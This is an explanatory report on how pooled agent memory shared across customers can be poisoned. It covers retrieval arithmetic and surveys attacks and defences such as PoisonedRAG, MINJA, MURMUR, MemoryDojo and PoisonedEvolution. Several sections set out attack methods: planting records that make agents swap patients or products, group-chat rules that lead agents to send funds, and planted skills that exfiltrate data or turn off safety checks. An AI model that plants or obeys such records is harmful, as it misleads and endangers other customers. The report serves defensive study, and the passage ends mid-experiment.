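# Poisoning risks in agent memory pooled across many customers

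## What pooled agent memory is and who can write to it

Pooled agent memory is a shared store of lessons, records or skills that several customers' AI agents write to and read from. A skill is a saved file of instructions for a recurring kind of task. Developers build these stores so that one customer's agent can avoid a mistake that another customer's agent has already made and fixed. Every contributor, meaning any customer whose interactions can end up in the store, therefore has some influence over the agents that serve the other customers. A contributor who deliberately gets a false or harmful lesson into the store has poisoned it. An honest contributor who draws the wrong conclusion while debugging can have much the same effect.

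### Agents and their memory

An AI agent is a large language model connected to tools such as a web browser or a code editor. It receives a task, then calls tools and reads the results until the task is finished. The record of one run, from request to outcome, is called a trajectory. At each step, the model works from its training and from the text in its context window, which is the limited amount of text it can take in at once.

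*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes episodic agents, which reset at the end of each task, from agents whose behaviour depends on state built up earlier. The safety argument for an episodic agent is that it behaves well if the current prompt is clean and the current tool calls are authorised. That argument fails for an agent with persistent memory, because the text steering it today may have arrived weeks ago in another session. Persistent memory also differs from a larger context window. As *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) points out, a larger window improves recall within a session, but its contents do not automatically carry over to later sessions or to other users.

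A store may hold far more notes than fit in the window, so the system has to choose a few. The usual tool is embedding search. An embedding model turns a piece of text into a vector, a long list of numbers, and its training pushes texts on similar subjects towards vectors that point in similar directions. The system computes one vector d for each stored note and one vector q for the query, then ranks the notes, commonly by cosine similarity:

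similarity(q, d) = (q · d) / (‖q‖ ‖d‖)

The score is 1 when the two vectors point the same way and close to 0 when the texts have little to do with each other. The system copies the k highest-scoring notes into the context window, with k often as small as five, and the model uses them to answer. This is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Some systems add a reranker, a second model that reads the query together with each candidate and scores the pair more carefully. Because the ranking measures closeness of subject, a false note about payment errors can score as high as a true one when the question is about payment errors.

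### One lesson, from task to use

*Shared Agent Knowledge Commons* (Wilson, 2026), a draft design for a knowledge-sharing system called cq, gives a harmless example. Web services answer each request with a status code, such as 200 for success or 429 when the client has sent too many requests. In Wilson's example, one version of the payment service Stripe's interface returns 200 even when it has refused a request because the client sent too many. The error message is in the body of the reply, so a program that checks only the code will miss it.

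Suppose a web shop asks its agent to connect the checkout to Stripe. The agent's first version treats every HTTP 200 response as a success, some test payments go missing, and the agent finds the error messages after a few failed attempts. The agent then writes a note to the pooled memory. In Wilson's format, the note has a short summary, a fuller explanation and an action (here, to check the response body for an error field before treating the request as successful). The note also includes metadata, such as an identifier for the proposer and the date of the last confirmation.

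Systems differ in how much the customer takes part in writing to memory. In cq, the agent proposes notes while it works, and a developer can also ask it to review a session for lessons, which the developer then approves or dismisses. AgentCore, Amazon's commercial service for running agents, needs no such approval. According to AWS's *Episodic memory strategy*, the software detects when an episode of work has ended and turns it into a structured record.

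Some systems then distil the raw records into a few general lessons or skills, usually with a language model. AgentCore calls its distilled lessons reflections and draws them from patterns across episodes. If other customers' agents have met the same quirk in a shipping service and a tax service, a distiller might combine their notes with the Stripe note into a rule to check the body of a reply for errors even when the status code indicates success. The merged rule covers more cases than the Stripe note, but it may have lost the service name and version number that a later reader would need to tell that the rule had gone out of date.

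How the note is stored determines which later queries can retrieve it. AgentCore indexes episodes by the user's intent and reflections by use case, so a note's stated purpose matters more to retrieval than its wording. Months later a second customer, a charity that wants to take donations, asks for a Stripe integration. Its agent queries the store, the note scores near the top, and the agent writes code that reads the reply body from the start. In Wilson's account, the developer never notices because the agent got it right the first time, and the charity would have no more reason to notice if the note were wrong.

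### Four scopes of sharing

The narrowest kind of agent memory covers a single user. Salesforce's *Agentic Memory* attaches stored facts and preferences to an individual, and any agent in the same data space that deals with that person can read them.

The next level of sharing is within one organisation or project. GitHub's Copilot keeps memories per code repository. According to GitHub (2026), only actions by contributors with write permission can create a memory, and only users with read permission on that repository benefit from it. Copilot loads the repository's most recent memories into the prompt instead of using embedding search. Each memory cites the lines of code that support it, and the agent is instructed to check those lines before relying on it. GitHub planted false memories with irrelevant or nonexistent citations and found that agents caught the contradictions in all its test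 cases. The check works because the evidence is in the same repository, whereas nothing in the web shop's own code can confirm or refute a claim about how Stripe's servers behave.

Whether AgentCore pools memory across users depends on a setting. A company that builds on it chooses the namespace, or storage path, for its reflections. One path keeps them to a single actor, typically one end user. With a shorter path, AgentCore draws insights from all actors under the same strategy. A business that uses AgentCore for customer support and picks the shorter path is pooling lessons across its customers. AWS warns developers about the privacy implications and suggests guardrails or per-actor reflection. The shorter path also lets one actor's episodes shape the guidance that everyone else's agent receives.

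The third scope is all customers of a vendor. The clearest commercial claim of sharing at this scope comes from Composio, which connects agents to more than a thousand apps. In a sponsored March 2026 episode of the Cognitive Revolution podcast, *Your Agent's Self-Improving Swiss Army Knife*, its chief technology officer, Karan Vaidya, said that when an agent reaches its goal by an indirect route, Composio converts the trajectory into skills that let the next agent take a direct one. It also turns repeated failures into warnings. According to Vaidya, some skills and improvements go to all customers, while others stay personal. He added that some recent improvements to Composio's Google Calendar tools happened without the staff knowing.

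Composio's written material is less definite. In the 2025 funding announcement *We raised $29M to make your agents stronger, smarter, and better*, Dash promised that when one agent masters a tool "every agent on our platform benefits instantly", but admitted "We're nowhere close." Composio's *Search Tools*, the reference page for the company's tool search, lists "known pitfalls" and recommended plan steps among the results an agent receives, without identifying whose usage they came from. Composio's *Security* promises that data from one project is not visible to another. The company could keep both promises by sharing lessons derived from the raw records while keeping the records themselves separate. But that separation would not stop a false lesson, which can cause harm without exposing anyone's data.

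*Smarter Together* (Tablan, Taylor and colleagues, 2025) presents Spark, a research system that pools memory across different users' coding agents. Spark treats every interaction as a possible learning event and curates the results without any effort from the participants. SkillClaw, another research system, evolves shared skills from many users' work.

The most widely shared form of pooled memory is a public commons. Stack Overflow (2026) launched one, Stack Overflow for Agents, in beta on 10 June 2026. Agents search it before they try to solve a problem themselves. An agent that finds no answer can draft an entry from what it has learned, but a human reviewer must approve the entry before it is published, as IT Brief reported.

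### cq: private stores beside a public commons

Mozilla.ai's cq combines several scopes of shared memory in one system, with gates between them. The company announced it in late March 2026, in a post titled *cq*, with a working prototype that included a local store, a server for teams and a screen for human review. In the design, a note starts in the local store of the agent that proposed it. It can then move to the organisation's store, and from there to a Global Commons that any agent may read. An agent looking for help searches the stores in that order. It can also confirm a note that worked or flag one that is out of date.

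Graduation copies a note upwards and leaves the original where it was. Companies first send notes through their own reviewers, who strip out anything specific to the company. Individuals handle less confidential material, so they can nominate a note for the commons directly, with automated filters and a lighter community review. Human reviewers at the border of the commons apply the same standard to both. The design's reputation rules reward confirmation from independent sources. Wilson's sample entry for the Stripe note shows 847 confirmations from 312 organisations, but those figures illustrate the format and do not describe real traffic.

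The hosted version, cq exchange, launched with much less than this. According to Mozilla.ai's launch post, *cq exchange*, each user got a private namespace behind a GitHub or Google login, and all agents could query a Global Commons for free. Only Mozilla.ai's staff could add to the commons. Nominations from outsiders and shared namespaces for organisations were still to come. The web shop's agent could save its Stripe note privately and read the commons, but the charity's agent could not see the note. Outside customers therefore could not directly poison or improve the commons. Mozilla.ai acknowledged that a commons curated only by its staff could not stay relevant, which is why it was building the nomination route.

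### What pooling gains

Vendors would have little reason to accept the risk if pooling did not help. *Learning from Others, Acting for You* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measures the benefit most carefully, using a system called ShareMem. Each user's agent keeps private collections of that user's preferences and of experiences, meaning procedures the agent has found useful. A language model tidies the private experiences, then merges accepted changes into a shared pool. For each new task, the system fetches up to 25 candidates from each relevant collection and picks at most five in total, so private and shared entries compete for the same places.

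Hu and colleagues tested four language models on three benchmarks. In Mind2Web, agents must choose the right element and action on recorded web pages; the study used 20 simulated users and 252 tasks. VitaBench 2.0 covers deliveries, travel and in-store services, with 56 users and 771 subtasks. MemoryCode tests whether generated code follows instructions from earlier sessions. In the main baseline, each agent has only its own user's memory. The ranges below cover all four models.

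| Benchmark and measure | No memory | Own memory only | Own memory plus shared pool | Gain from sharing (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mind2Web, correct steps (%) | 32.2–38.1 | 40.7–45.3 | 43.1–48.0 | 2.4–4.1 |
| VitaBench 2.0, average task success (%) | 5.5–8.7 | 18.3–26.9 | 19.7–29.1 | 1.3–2.5 |
| MemoryCode, score out of 100 | 1.4–2.6 | 56.2–78.4 | 57.6–78.5 | 0.2–2.9 |

Sharing improved every model's results on all three measures, but most of the improvement over an agent without memory came from the user's own history. Another baseline, which shared users' preferences as well as their experiences, scored below ShareMem for every model on VitaBench's average success and on MemoryCode, partly because agents sometimes applied another user's preference even though it was labeled as that user's.

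The Mind2Web gain also depends on how much relevant experience users already have. In the main test, users had no experience of the websites in their tasks. When Hu and colleagues reassigned the training tasks so that about half of the relevant experience was already local, the gain fell from 4.1 points to 1.3, and at 99% coverage it disappeared (−0.1). Pooling therefore helps most when customers have no experience of their own with a task, but those customers also have nothing of their own to compare a bad entry with. ShareMem lost 5.9 points when agents' own, less reliable runs replaced human demonstrations, while private memory lost 1.5. Hu and colleagues caution that this does not prove private memory more robust, since it held nothing about the sites under test. Still, ordinary errors in the source material reached the pool's readers without an attacker.

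Merging also shrinks the pool. On the three MemoryCode subsets, with one of the models, the shared pool ended up with 40, 17 and 1 entries, while a version that only added entries held more than 460 on each subset. The smaller pools gave better scores, but each surviving entry also becomes a candidate for far more queries. When a pool has 25 entries or fewer, every entry is a candidate for every query.

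There is evidence from live products at the narrower scope. In a randomised comparison on real work, GitHub found that developers merged 90% of the coding agent's pull requests (proposed code changes) when it had repository memory and 83% when it did not. This effect is larger than ShareMem's, but GitHub compared memory with no memory, and all the contributors already had permission to change the code.

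### Who the attacker is

In most of what follows, the attacker is an ordinary customer. They can send requests, upload files, point the agent at web pages and give feedback on the results. They cannot edit the memory store directly, change how retrieval works or read other customers' sessions. Anything they plant gets into the store only if the agent saves it through its normal process.

Lin and colleagues sort attacks on memory by the access they need. Some require direct write access to the stored collection, which ordinary customers do not have. Others need only the ability to send queries, and the survey cites MINJA, a 2025 attack, as showing that queries alone can put lasting malicious records into memory. Still others need no account, because the attacker controls a web page that someone else's agent visits.

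One attacker may also open many accounts that look like separate customers, which security researchers call Sybil identities. The extra accounts let the attacker raise the poisoning ratio (the attacker's records divided by all records in the batch or pool) and fake agreement in systems that treat repeated reports as confirmation.

How far this attacker gets depends first on the pool's scope. Copilot excludes anyone without write permission, and cq exchange launched with a commons that outsiders could not write to. A vendor-wide pool that fills automatically from everyday use is exposed because any customer can contribute to it.

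### Entry, use and harm

Studies of poisoned memory report an attack success rate, the share of trials in which the intended effect occurs, but they do not all count the same effect. Some count a trial as a success when the false note gets into the store in a form that keeps its meaning. Others start with the note already inside and measure whether an agent retrieves it and acts on it. A few follow the action through to a bad result, such as a wrong payment or a leaked file. Lin and colleagues make this point about one study of delayed attacks, whose main protocol measures writing separately from later use, so that its activation rate is not the success rate of the whole attack. For a single relevant task the three combine as

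P(harm) = P(entry) × P(use, given entry) × P(harm, given use)

As an invented example, suppose a false version of the Stripe note has a 90% chance of entering the pool, an agent on a relevant task then has a 20% chance of retrieving and following it, and following it has a 50% chance of doing damage. The overall chance of damage on each relevant task is 9%, far below the 90% that a study of entry alone would report. In a private store, that 9% applies to one customer's tasks, but in a pool, a thousand relevant tasks from other customers would lead to 90 bad outcomes on average. Those outcomes would not be independent, because they all depend on whether the note enters the pool. If it does, the expected number is 100, and if it doesn't, there are none.

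## Poisoned records that other customers' agents retrieve

A false note in a pool does no harm until another customer's agent reads it and acts on it. Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, split this step into two conditions when they attacked systems that answer questions from a large text collection. The retrieval condition is that the bad text ranks among the k items the search returns for the victim's query. The generation condition is that the model, with that text in its context window, gives the answer the attacker wants or, in the case of an agent, takes the action. The middle term in the formula for P(harm) is therefore itself a product:

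P(use, given entry) = P(retrieved) × P(followed, given retrieved)

Zou and colleagues also tested attacks that met only one of the conditions, using Natural Questions, a benchmark of real search queries. Texts that closely matched a question but asserted nothing filled all five places in the search results, yet the model gave the attacker's answer only 3% of the time. Strings that a program had tuned to force the answer never appeared in the results and succeeded 2% of the time. Texts that met both conditions succeeded 97% of the time.

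Meeting both conditions does not always take skill. In another test, Zou and colleagues inserted false passages without adding any text to help them rank. On Natural Questions, about half of these passages were retrieved, and the attack succeeded on 69% of questions. On HotpotQA, a benchmark whose questions need facts from more than one article, nearly all of the passages were retrieved, and the attack succeeded on every question. A language model had deliberately written each passage to support a particular wrong answer. But a customer who makes an honest mistake in a clear note about Stripe errors will also produce a record that matches questions about Stripe errors.

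### Why a bigger pool does not dilute a bad record

A false note remains just as likely to be retrieved as the pool grows if the new notes score below it on the query. Suppose the pool holds 1,000 notes and the charity's agent retrieves the five with the highest scores. For its query about refused Stripe requests, two honest Stripe notes score 0.81 and 0.74, a false one scores 0.78, and the other 997 score below 0.40, so the false note ranks second. The vendor then signs up many more customers, and the pool grows to a million notes. The new customers work on calendars and shipping labels, and none of their notes scores above 0.40 on the Stripe query. The false note still ranks second, although the poisoning ratio has fallen from one in a thousand to one in a million.

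A record makes the results whenever fewer than k others score higher, so the only records that can push it out are those that match the query at least as well. Suppose n honest notes answer the charity's question, and the false note matches it neither better nor worse than they do, so that every ranking is equally likely. Once there are enough of these notes to fill the k places,

P(retrieved) = k / (n + 1)

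With k = 5, the false note is certain to appear in the results if there are only four honest ones. Its chance of appearing falls to 50% with nine honest notes and to 5% with 99. An attacker can raise the chance by adding more records. If the pool contains t = 5 of the attacker's notes and 95 honest ones, at least one of the five appears in the results 23% of the time.

The formula assumes that the attacker's notes match the query no better than honest ones. An attacker who can write better-matching notes will rank first however large n is. The attacker can also pick a question that few customers have asked. In the ShareMem experiments, pooling helped most when users had no experience of the task. If other customers also have little experience of it, n is small and a false note has almost no competition.

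### PoisonedRAG and AgentPoison: attackers who write to the store directly

The results of PoisonedRAG fit this arithmetic. Zou and colleagues used three collections of 2.7, 5.2 and 8.8 million passages, with 100 target questions for each. They inserted five false texts per question, which for the smallest collection is about one text in half a million. Google's PaLM 2 answered each question from the five best-matching passages, and the attacker's chosen wrong answer appeared in 97%, 99% and 91% of replies, respectively. They then put the same questions to a chatbot built on 21 million Wikipedia passages, again with five false texts per question, and the rates were 95%, 100% and 94%. The collections differed in content as well as size, so the comparison is not a clean test of dilution, but the extra passages gave no visible protection.

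The attacker had to know the target question and be able to add text to the collection, for example by editing Wikipedia. They did not need to see the rest of the collection or access the model or the search system. A version of the attack that used the search model's internal parameters did no better overall. The wording of the question mattered little. When a language model rephrased each question before the search, the attack still succeeded 79% to 93% of the time. The false texts appeared in the results for 0.3% of other questions and changed none of the answers.

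The main experiment favoured the attacker because only five passages were retrieved, and nearly all of them were the attacker's five false texts. When Zou and colleagues retrieved 50 passages, only about a tenth were false, and the attack's success rate on HotpotQA fell to 41%. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) argues that PoisonedRAG works only when the false texts outnumber the retrieved texts that contain the correct answer. The 41% result does not necessarily contradict this, since many of the 45 honest passages may not have contained the answer. The success rate was also lower when an agent ran its own searches over several steps, at 72%, 58% and 52% on the three sets of questions.

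AgentPoison, published by Zhaorun Chen and colleagues in 2024, applied the idea to agent memory. *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) explains that the attacker writes records pairing a trigger, a particular piece of text, with a harmful action. When a later query contains the trigger, the agent retrieves those records and copies the action. The attacker needs direct write access to the memory and a way to get the trigger into the victim's query, and an ordinary customer of a pooled service has neither.

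### MINJA: poisoning a shared memory through ordinary queries

Dong and colleagues designed their own attack, MINJA, to work without either of these powers. The attacker can only send queries and read the replies, like any other user. Their only assumption about the system is that all users share a memory bank, which makes MINJA the closest of these early attacks to pooled memory.

In the medical version, the attacker wants every question about one patient to return a second patient's data. The attacker asks a routine question about the first patient and adds a plausible claim that leads the agent to look up the second. The agent saves its reasoning as a record. The attacker repeats this with a shorter claim each time, until the saved record pairs an ordinary-looking question with the wrong lookup. When another user asks about the first patient, the agent retrieves such records as worked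 examples and follows them. The attacker has to know the term to target, here a patient number, and roughly what other users will ask about it.

The table shows results for agents running on GPT-4 and GPT-4o. An attack query counted as entered if it made the agent produce the bad reasoning. The last column gives the share of later queries about the victim that led to the same reasoning.

| Agent and data | What the attacker swaps | Entered (%) | Later queries affected (%) |
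|---|---|---|---|
| Medical records, MIMIC-III | One patient for another | 95.6 | 57.0 |
| Medical records, eICU | One drug for another | 98.5 | 90.0 |
| Online shopping, Webshop | One product for another | 96.3–99.3 | 77.4–98.9 |
| Exam questions, MMLU | The right answer for a wrong one | 100 | 68.9 |

These rates come from very small memories. In most tests the attacker sent 15 queries while other users sent 50, so nearly a quarter of the traffic was malicious. None of the other users' queries concerned the victim. The medical and exam agents saved every run. The shopping agent saved only runs that the user judged successful, but the attacker judged the runs from their own queries.

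### MURMUR: one user's message in everyone's context

An agent that serves a group chat can keep everyone's messages in its context window as one running transcript, so it sees an attacker's message without having to search for it. *MURMUR* (Patlan, Sheng and colleagues, November 2025) measured how often such a message changes what the agent does for other people. It adapted existing tests of airline booking, office work and Slack messaging to several simultaneous users, played by a language model. The attacker posted what looked like a standing rule for the agent. The attack succeeded if the agent carried out the attacker's chosen actions while serving someone else.

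With one attack and one honest task in each session, the success rates were as follows.

| Model | No filter (%) | With an input filter (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 84.9 | 56.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 69.4 | 43.3 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 51.0 | 30.7 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 18.8 | 6.8 |

The filter was a small model trained to spot malicious instructions. GPT-4.1-nano may have scored low only because it was bad at following instructions of any kind.

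The effect also lasted after the attacker stopped sending messages. When five honest tasks ran in the same session, the attack compromised at least one of them in about 59% of Slack sessions, 61% of airline sessions and 86% of office sessions. In most of the sessions where it succeeded, it compromised at least four of the five.

Patlan and colleagues compared this with ordinary prompt injection, in which the malicious instruction is in a document or a tool's output. On the office and Slack tests, prompt injection succeeded at most 3.8% of the time. These models had evidently learned to resist instructions in documents but not instructions from another user. A pooled lesson isn't clearly either kind, because it comes from another customer but reaches the agent as its own memory.

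The researchers reproduced the attack on two live products, using their own accounts on a private server. Continua, a group-chat assistant, put the attacker's link into another user's reminder. ElizaOS, a framework for agents that handle cryptocurrency, sent funds to another user's account. As a first defence, the researchers used a classifier to sort users into groups by task and gave the agent only the history of the group it was serving. This cut attack success to zero in all three tests, but the completion rate for Slack tasks dropped from 81.3% to 66.7%. Members of the same group can still attack one another. The defence also blocks the sharing between groups that a pool of lessons is meant to provide.

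### Stores that already hold honest records

MINJA's high success rates depended partly on how little else was in memory. When Dong and colleagues raised the number of honest queries from 25 to 100 and kept the attacker's at 15, success fell from 68.9% to 31.1% on MIMIC-III, but only from 95.6% to 88.9% on eICU, and it barely changed on Webshop. They suggest that questions about MIMIC-III patients are short and similar in form, so honest records about other patients rank close to the malicious ones. In terms of the dilution example, these records counted towards n even though they were about someone else.

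Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, repeated the medical attack and found a much larger effect. The attacker sent two queries, and the agent retrieved up to three records. With an empty memory, the attack succeeded 62% of the time on GPT-4o-mini and 53% on Llama 3.1 8B. When the memory started with six legitimate records, four of them general health queries and two about the victim patient, success fell to 6.67% on GPT-4o-mini and to zero on Llama.

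The two models seem to have resisted for different reasons. On GPT-4o-mini, the measured injection rate fell from 100% to 27%. Sunil and colleagues attribute this drop to honest records about the victim outranking the malicious ones. On Llama, the injection rate stayed near 100%, but the model followed the correct examples. Honest records can therefore work against either condition.

The experiment used one pair of patients and 50 variants of the attack. Its search ranked records by edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into another. A malicious record that names a second patient is more distant by that measure, so the result may not carry over to embedding search. The most useful difference from the original study is that Sunil and colleagues included two correct records about the victim, while Dong and colleagues kept the victim out of other users'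 queries. Those two records may have protected the agent more than dozens of records on other subjects.

A history of legitimate work doesn't always protect an agent from memory poisoning. In *When Agents Remember Too Much* (July 2026), Torres, Shrestha and Misra attacked personal assistants whose memories already held a simulated five-day working week of emails, meetings and calendar events. The attacker could only send the user an email or a calendar invitation. Across five agent designs and four models, about 98% of the malicious messages survived in memory, and the attack changed the agent's later behaviour about 60% of the time.

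One week of one person's correspondence probably contains few records on any particular question. Some false records can also look like updates. In one of the scenarios, an email claims that a colleague's address has changed, and older records of the correct address do not clearly contradict that. Similarly, an agent could accept a false note that Stripe changed its interface last week, despite many accurate notes in the pool.

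ExpeL resisted best of the five designs, with rates between 28% and 63% depending on the model. ExpeL stores past action plans, which the agent treats as examples, whereas the other four mostly store facts. Torres and colleagues think this made the agent less likely to accept a false record as authoritative.

### Duplicate filters and write rules

Removing duplicates could limit how many retrieved records come from one contributor. Torres and colleagues argue that it would defeat Zombie Agents, an earlier attack that relies on an agent storing the same text hundreds of times, but they did not test this. Zou and colleagues tested a filter that removes exact copies against PoisonedRAG, an attack that needs only five false texts. The filter left every success rate unchanged because each text was worded differently. A system could instead merge records that mean the same thing, but merging has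 its own risks when a language model distils the records into general skills.

Rules about what the agent may save have more evidence behind them. Torres and colleagues first tested A-MAC, an existing method that admits records according to how useful they look, and found that it let in 84% of malicious records on average. They then wrote a stricter rule, in which a language model scores each candidate on seven points, including whether it could redirect the agent's behaviour and how far to trust its source. A second model checks the first one's verdict for signs of manipulation. This rule cut the share of malicious records admitted to 15% on average with GPT-5.4-mini, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash, but Llama 3.1 8B applied it badly and let in 77%.

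A second check at retrieval brought the success rate of the whole attack below 12% on the three stronger models and to about 20% on Llama. The agents lost little accuracy on ordinary questions about the working week.

These figures would probably look worse in a pool. The strict rule gives its highest trust score to statements from the user, on the assumption that attackers write from outside. In a pool the attacker is also a user, so the web shop's false note would get the same score as the charity's true one. The attackers in the study also did not know about the defence, so they did not try to get around it.

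Filters built to catch prompt injection do worse, because they look for commands and a false record may contain none. Torres and colleagues tested PromptArmor, which uses a language model to look for injected instructions. It caught 85% of malicious messages containing commands but only 6% of those containing false claims or polite requests. Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, tested PromptArmor on a different set of attacks. It caught 84% of those with an explicit signal and 42.5% of those that read like legitimate content.

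### Agents and memory systems in 2026

Dash and colleagues introduced MPBench in June 2026 to measure separately whether malicious content is written to an agent's memory and whether the agent later uses it. It has 3,240 test cases, in which the content reaches the agent through web pages, emails, files and tool outputs. They compared two agent systems, OpenClaw and HERMES, both running on the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B. They counted a write as successful if the agent's memory contained the attacker's instruction or a paraphrase of it. For the successful writes, they checked whether the instruction influenced the agent's response in a new session.

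| | OpenClaw | HERMES |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious write succeeds (%) | 34.25 | 66.67 |
| Later influence, given a successful write (%) | 17.40 | 64.70 |

Multiplying the two rates for each type of attack and then averaging gives about 5% for OpenClaw and 43% for HERMES. HERMES saves information more readily and loads its saved memory into the prompt at the start of every session, whereas OpenClaw reads its memory only when the agent decides to search it. The difference was greatest for false facts that contained no instruction, which OpenClaw saved in 8% of cases and HERMES in 64.5%. This type of attack also most resembles a false lesson from a customer.

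Dash and colleagues conclude that agents which write and retrieve more freely are easier to poison. Their evidence supports this, but it comes from two agents that ran on the same model and differed in several ways at once. They also excluded shared memories from their threat model, so these rates are for an outsider attacking one user's agent.

In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) examined writing to memory separately from retrieval in five memory systems. A-MEM stores linked notes, Graphiti stores a graph of facts and relations, and Mem0 stores extracted facts. Letta combines an always-visible core memory with searchable archives, and Memora links extracted facts to the episodes they came from. Each test run was a sequence of office, travel, banking or Slack tasks with a shared memory. The attacker's text appeared once, in a tool's output, and Yang and colleagues tracked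 it through the later tasks.

With GPT-5.6-Luna and a basic version of the attack, Mem0 kept some form of the malicious text in 61% of runs, and the other four systems kept it in at least 98%. The risk also depended on how often a system retrieved the text, which varied widely among those four. A-MEM retrieved it on 90% of later tasks, and the agent did what the attacker wanted on 21% of them. Graphiti retrieved it on only 33%, and the agent complied on 8%. Graphiti often stores the full text of a session but returns only short facts from its graph, which can leave out the attacker's instruction.

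An agent can have this kind of protection and still do its work. In the same runs, Graphiti completed 80% of legitimate tasks, more than any other system. In a later test with longer histories, though, it correctly answered 70% of questions about old conversations, compared with 77% for A-MEM.

Yang and colleagues also had a language model refine the attack for each memory system, using a description of how that system stores and retrieves text. This raised the share of affected later tasks by 2 to 31 percentage points. The refined attacks also worked on three other models, GPT-5.4-mini, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GLM-5.3-Flash. Across all four models, the agent did what the attacker wanted on 24% to 49% of later tasks with A-MEM and Memora, and on less than 10% with Graphiti. With GLM-5.3-Flash, Letta returned the malicious text on every later task, but the agent followed it on only 15%.

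The next table shows the percentage of later tasks on which GPT-5.6-Luna did what the attacker wanted. The first two columns cover the refined attack on tasks of one kind, and the last two cover sequences that mix all four kinds.

| Memory system | One kind of task, attack at the start | One kind of task, attack midway | Mixed tasks, no earlier history | Mixed tasks, after about 50 earlier conversations |
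|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 44.0 | 31.9 | 8.2 | 4.7 |
| Graphiti | 9.3 | 4.5 | 2.7 | 1.5 |
| Letta | 46.3 | 6.7 | 14.3 | 0.0 |
| Mem0 | 21.0 | 25.0 | 6.4 | 2.6 |
| Memora | 29.8 | 23.4 | 8.4 | 5.3 |

Existing memories weakened the attack in nearly every case. The earlier conversations in the last column were ordinary chats, such as requests for documentary recommendations, yet they cut the rate for every system. A-MEM and Memora retrieved the malicious text on over 30 percentage points fewer tasks, but when it was retrieved, the model followed it about as often as before. It looks like the ordinary memories competed with the malicious text for places in the results. The dilution is greater than the worked example would predict, probably because the malicious text was only loosely related to many of the tasks and so was easier to displace. A note that exactly answers the charity's question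 would be harder to displace.

MemoryDojo shows how a low rate per task can add up. Memora's rate in the last column is 5.3% per task, but the agent did what the attacker wanted at least once in 45% of the runs, which had between 5 and 60 tasks each. MemoryDojo gives each agent its own memory, so it does not show how far a record would travel through a vendor's pool.

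## Poisoned lessons distilled from many customers' work

In a store of raw records, a false note does harm only when an agent's search retrieves it. Distillation can remove that requirement. If the language model that turns records into skills includes the false lesson in a skill, every agent that loads the skill reads it, including agents whose searches would never have retrieved the original note. The attacker no longer has to make planted records outrank honest ones, but does have to get the model to treat a few planted records as experience worth passing on.

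### How SkillClaw and Trace2Skill turn records into skills

Ma, Yang and colleagues (2026) describe SkillClaw, a system close to the vendor-wide sharing that Composio talks about. Each user works with their own agent, and SkillClaw records every session, including the agent's actions, the results of its tool calls and the user's responses. It groups the sessions by skill, so all users' spreadsheet sessions end up together. A language model called the evolver then reads each group alongside the current skill. It can refine the skill, create a new one for a recurring procedure that no skill covers, or skip the update if the evidence is too weak. The evolver uses successful sessions to decide which parts of the skill to leave alone and failed ones to decide what to fix.

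At night, SkillClaw runs the old and new versions of the skill on relevant tasks from that day, and a model compares the outcomes. If the new version does better, all users' agents get it the next morning. In a six-day test with eight users and the model Qwen3-Max, scores rose by 6 to 12 points in the four task categories that Ma and colleagues reported.

The evolver is instructed to skip an update when in doubt, and to keep technical facts, such as the address of a service, unless the evidence clearly shows a change. For example, several sessions might fail with the old value and succeed with a new one. This is a sensible way to stop one user's quirk from becoming everyone's procedure, but the rule doesn't require the sessions to come from different users.

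*Trace2Skill* (Ni, Liu and colleagues, 2026) puts more steps between the records and the skill. An agent works through tasks with known answers, and the system separates the successes from the failures. One analyst model reads each successful run and notes what worked. Another investigates each failure and can open the files involved, compare the output with the right answer and test a fix. The system drops any failure that this analyst cannot explain. Each remaining run produces one proposed edit to the skill. A merging step combines the edits in groups, repeating until one edit is left, and is told to prefer recurring patterns and discard one-offs. In one run with 323 proposed edits, four procedures dominated, each cited by between 16% and 55% of the edits.

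Distilling lessons has advantages over retrieving them individually. On a spreadsheet benchmark, the larger of two Qwen models passed 69.8% of tasks with a skill distilled by Trace2Skill, compared with 56.0% when it retrieved single lessons from the same runs.

### Three conditions for a poisoned skill

*When Experience Becomes Instruction* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports attacks on both systems using a method called PoisonedEvolution. The attacker is an ordinary customer who can read the current skill but not the evolver's instructions.

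The attack has to meet three conditions. The planted records must pass any filter and reach the evolver, which Chen and colleagues call inclusion. The evolver must then credit the behaviour as a reusable lesson and not dismiss it as an accident (attribution). Finally, the behaviour must survive summarising and merging into the text of the skill (realisation). Together they make up the first factor in the formula for P(harm):

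P(entry) = P(included) × P(credited, given included) × P(written, given credited)

Suppose an attacker wants a shared payments skill to tell agents that they can skip checking Stripe's reply body for errors. The attacker can easily get sessions included, because they are genuine payment tasks that used the skill. It is harder to get the evolver to credit their success to the skipped check. The evolver has good reason to ignore a single session that skips the check and happens to end well. But if three sessions for different shops all seem to have gone well because the agent skipped the check, they look like the recurring patterns that the evolver is supposed to find. Even then, the evolver might lose the advice when it rewrites the skill.

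Chen and colleagues consider attribution the main obstacle, and their tests on SkillClaw support this. The planted behaviour entered the skill in 8 of 25 trials when it appeared at a single point in otherwise normal records, and in 11 when it was spread in fragments across records. When the records presented the behaviour as the reason the task succeeded, it entered the skill in all 25.

How well the behaviour fitted the work also mattered. Advice tailored to spreadsheet tasks entered in 25 of 25 trials, and generic advice entered in 18. A version that placed the behaviour in a side message never entered. The versions differed in both wording and position, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of either.

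### Results with three planted records in thirty

The main experiment on SkillClaw used an existing skill for working with Excel files. Each batch had 30 records, three of them from the attacker. Chen and colleagues tested four harmful behaviours: sending out sensitive data, deleting source files, downloading software packages from a different source, and turning off safety checks. They used harmless stand-ins for the real targets. They ran 25 trials for each behaviour with each of six models as the evolver. A trial counted as a success if a rule written in advance detected the behaviour in text newly added to the skill.

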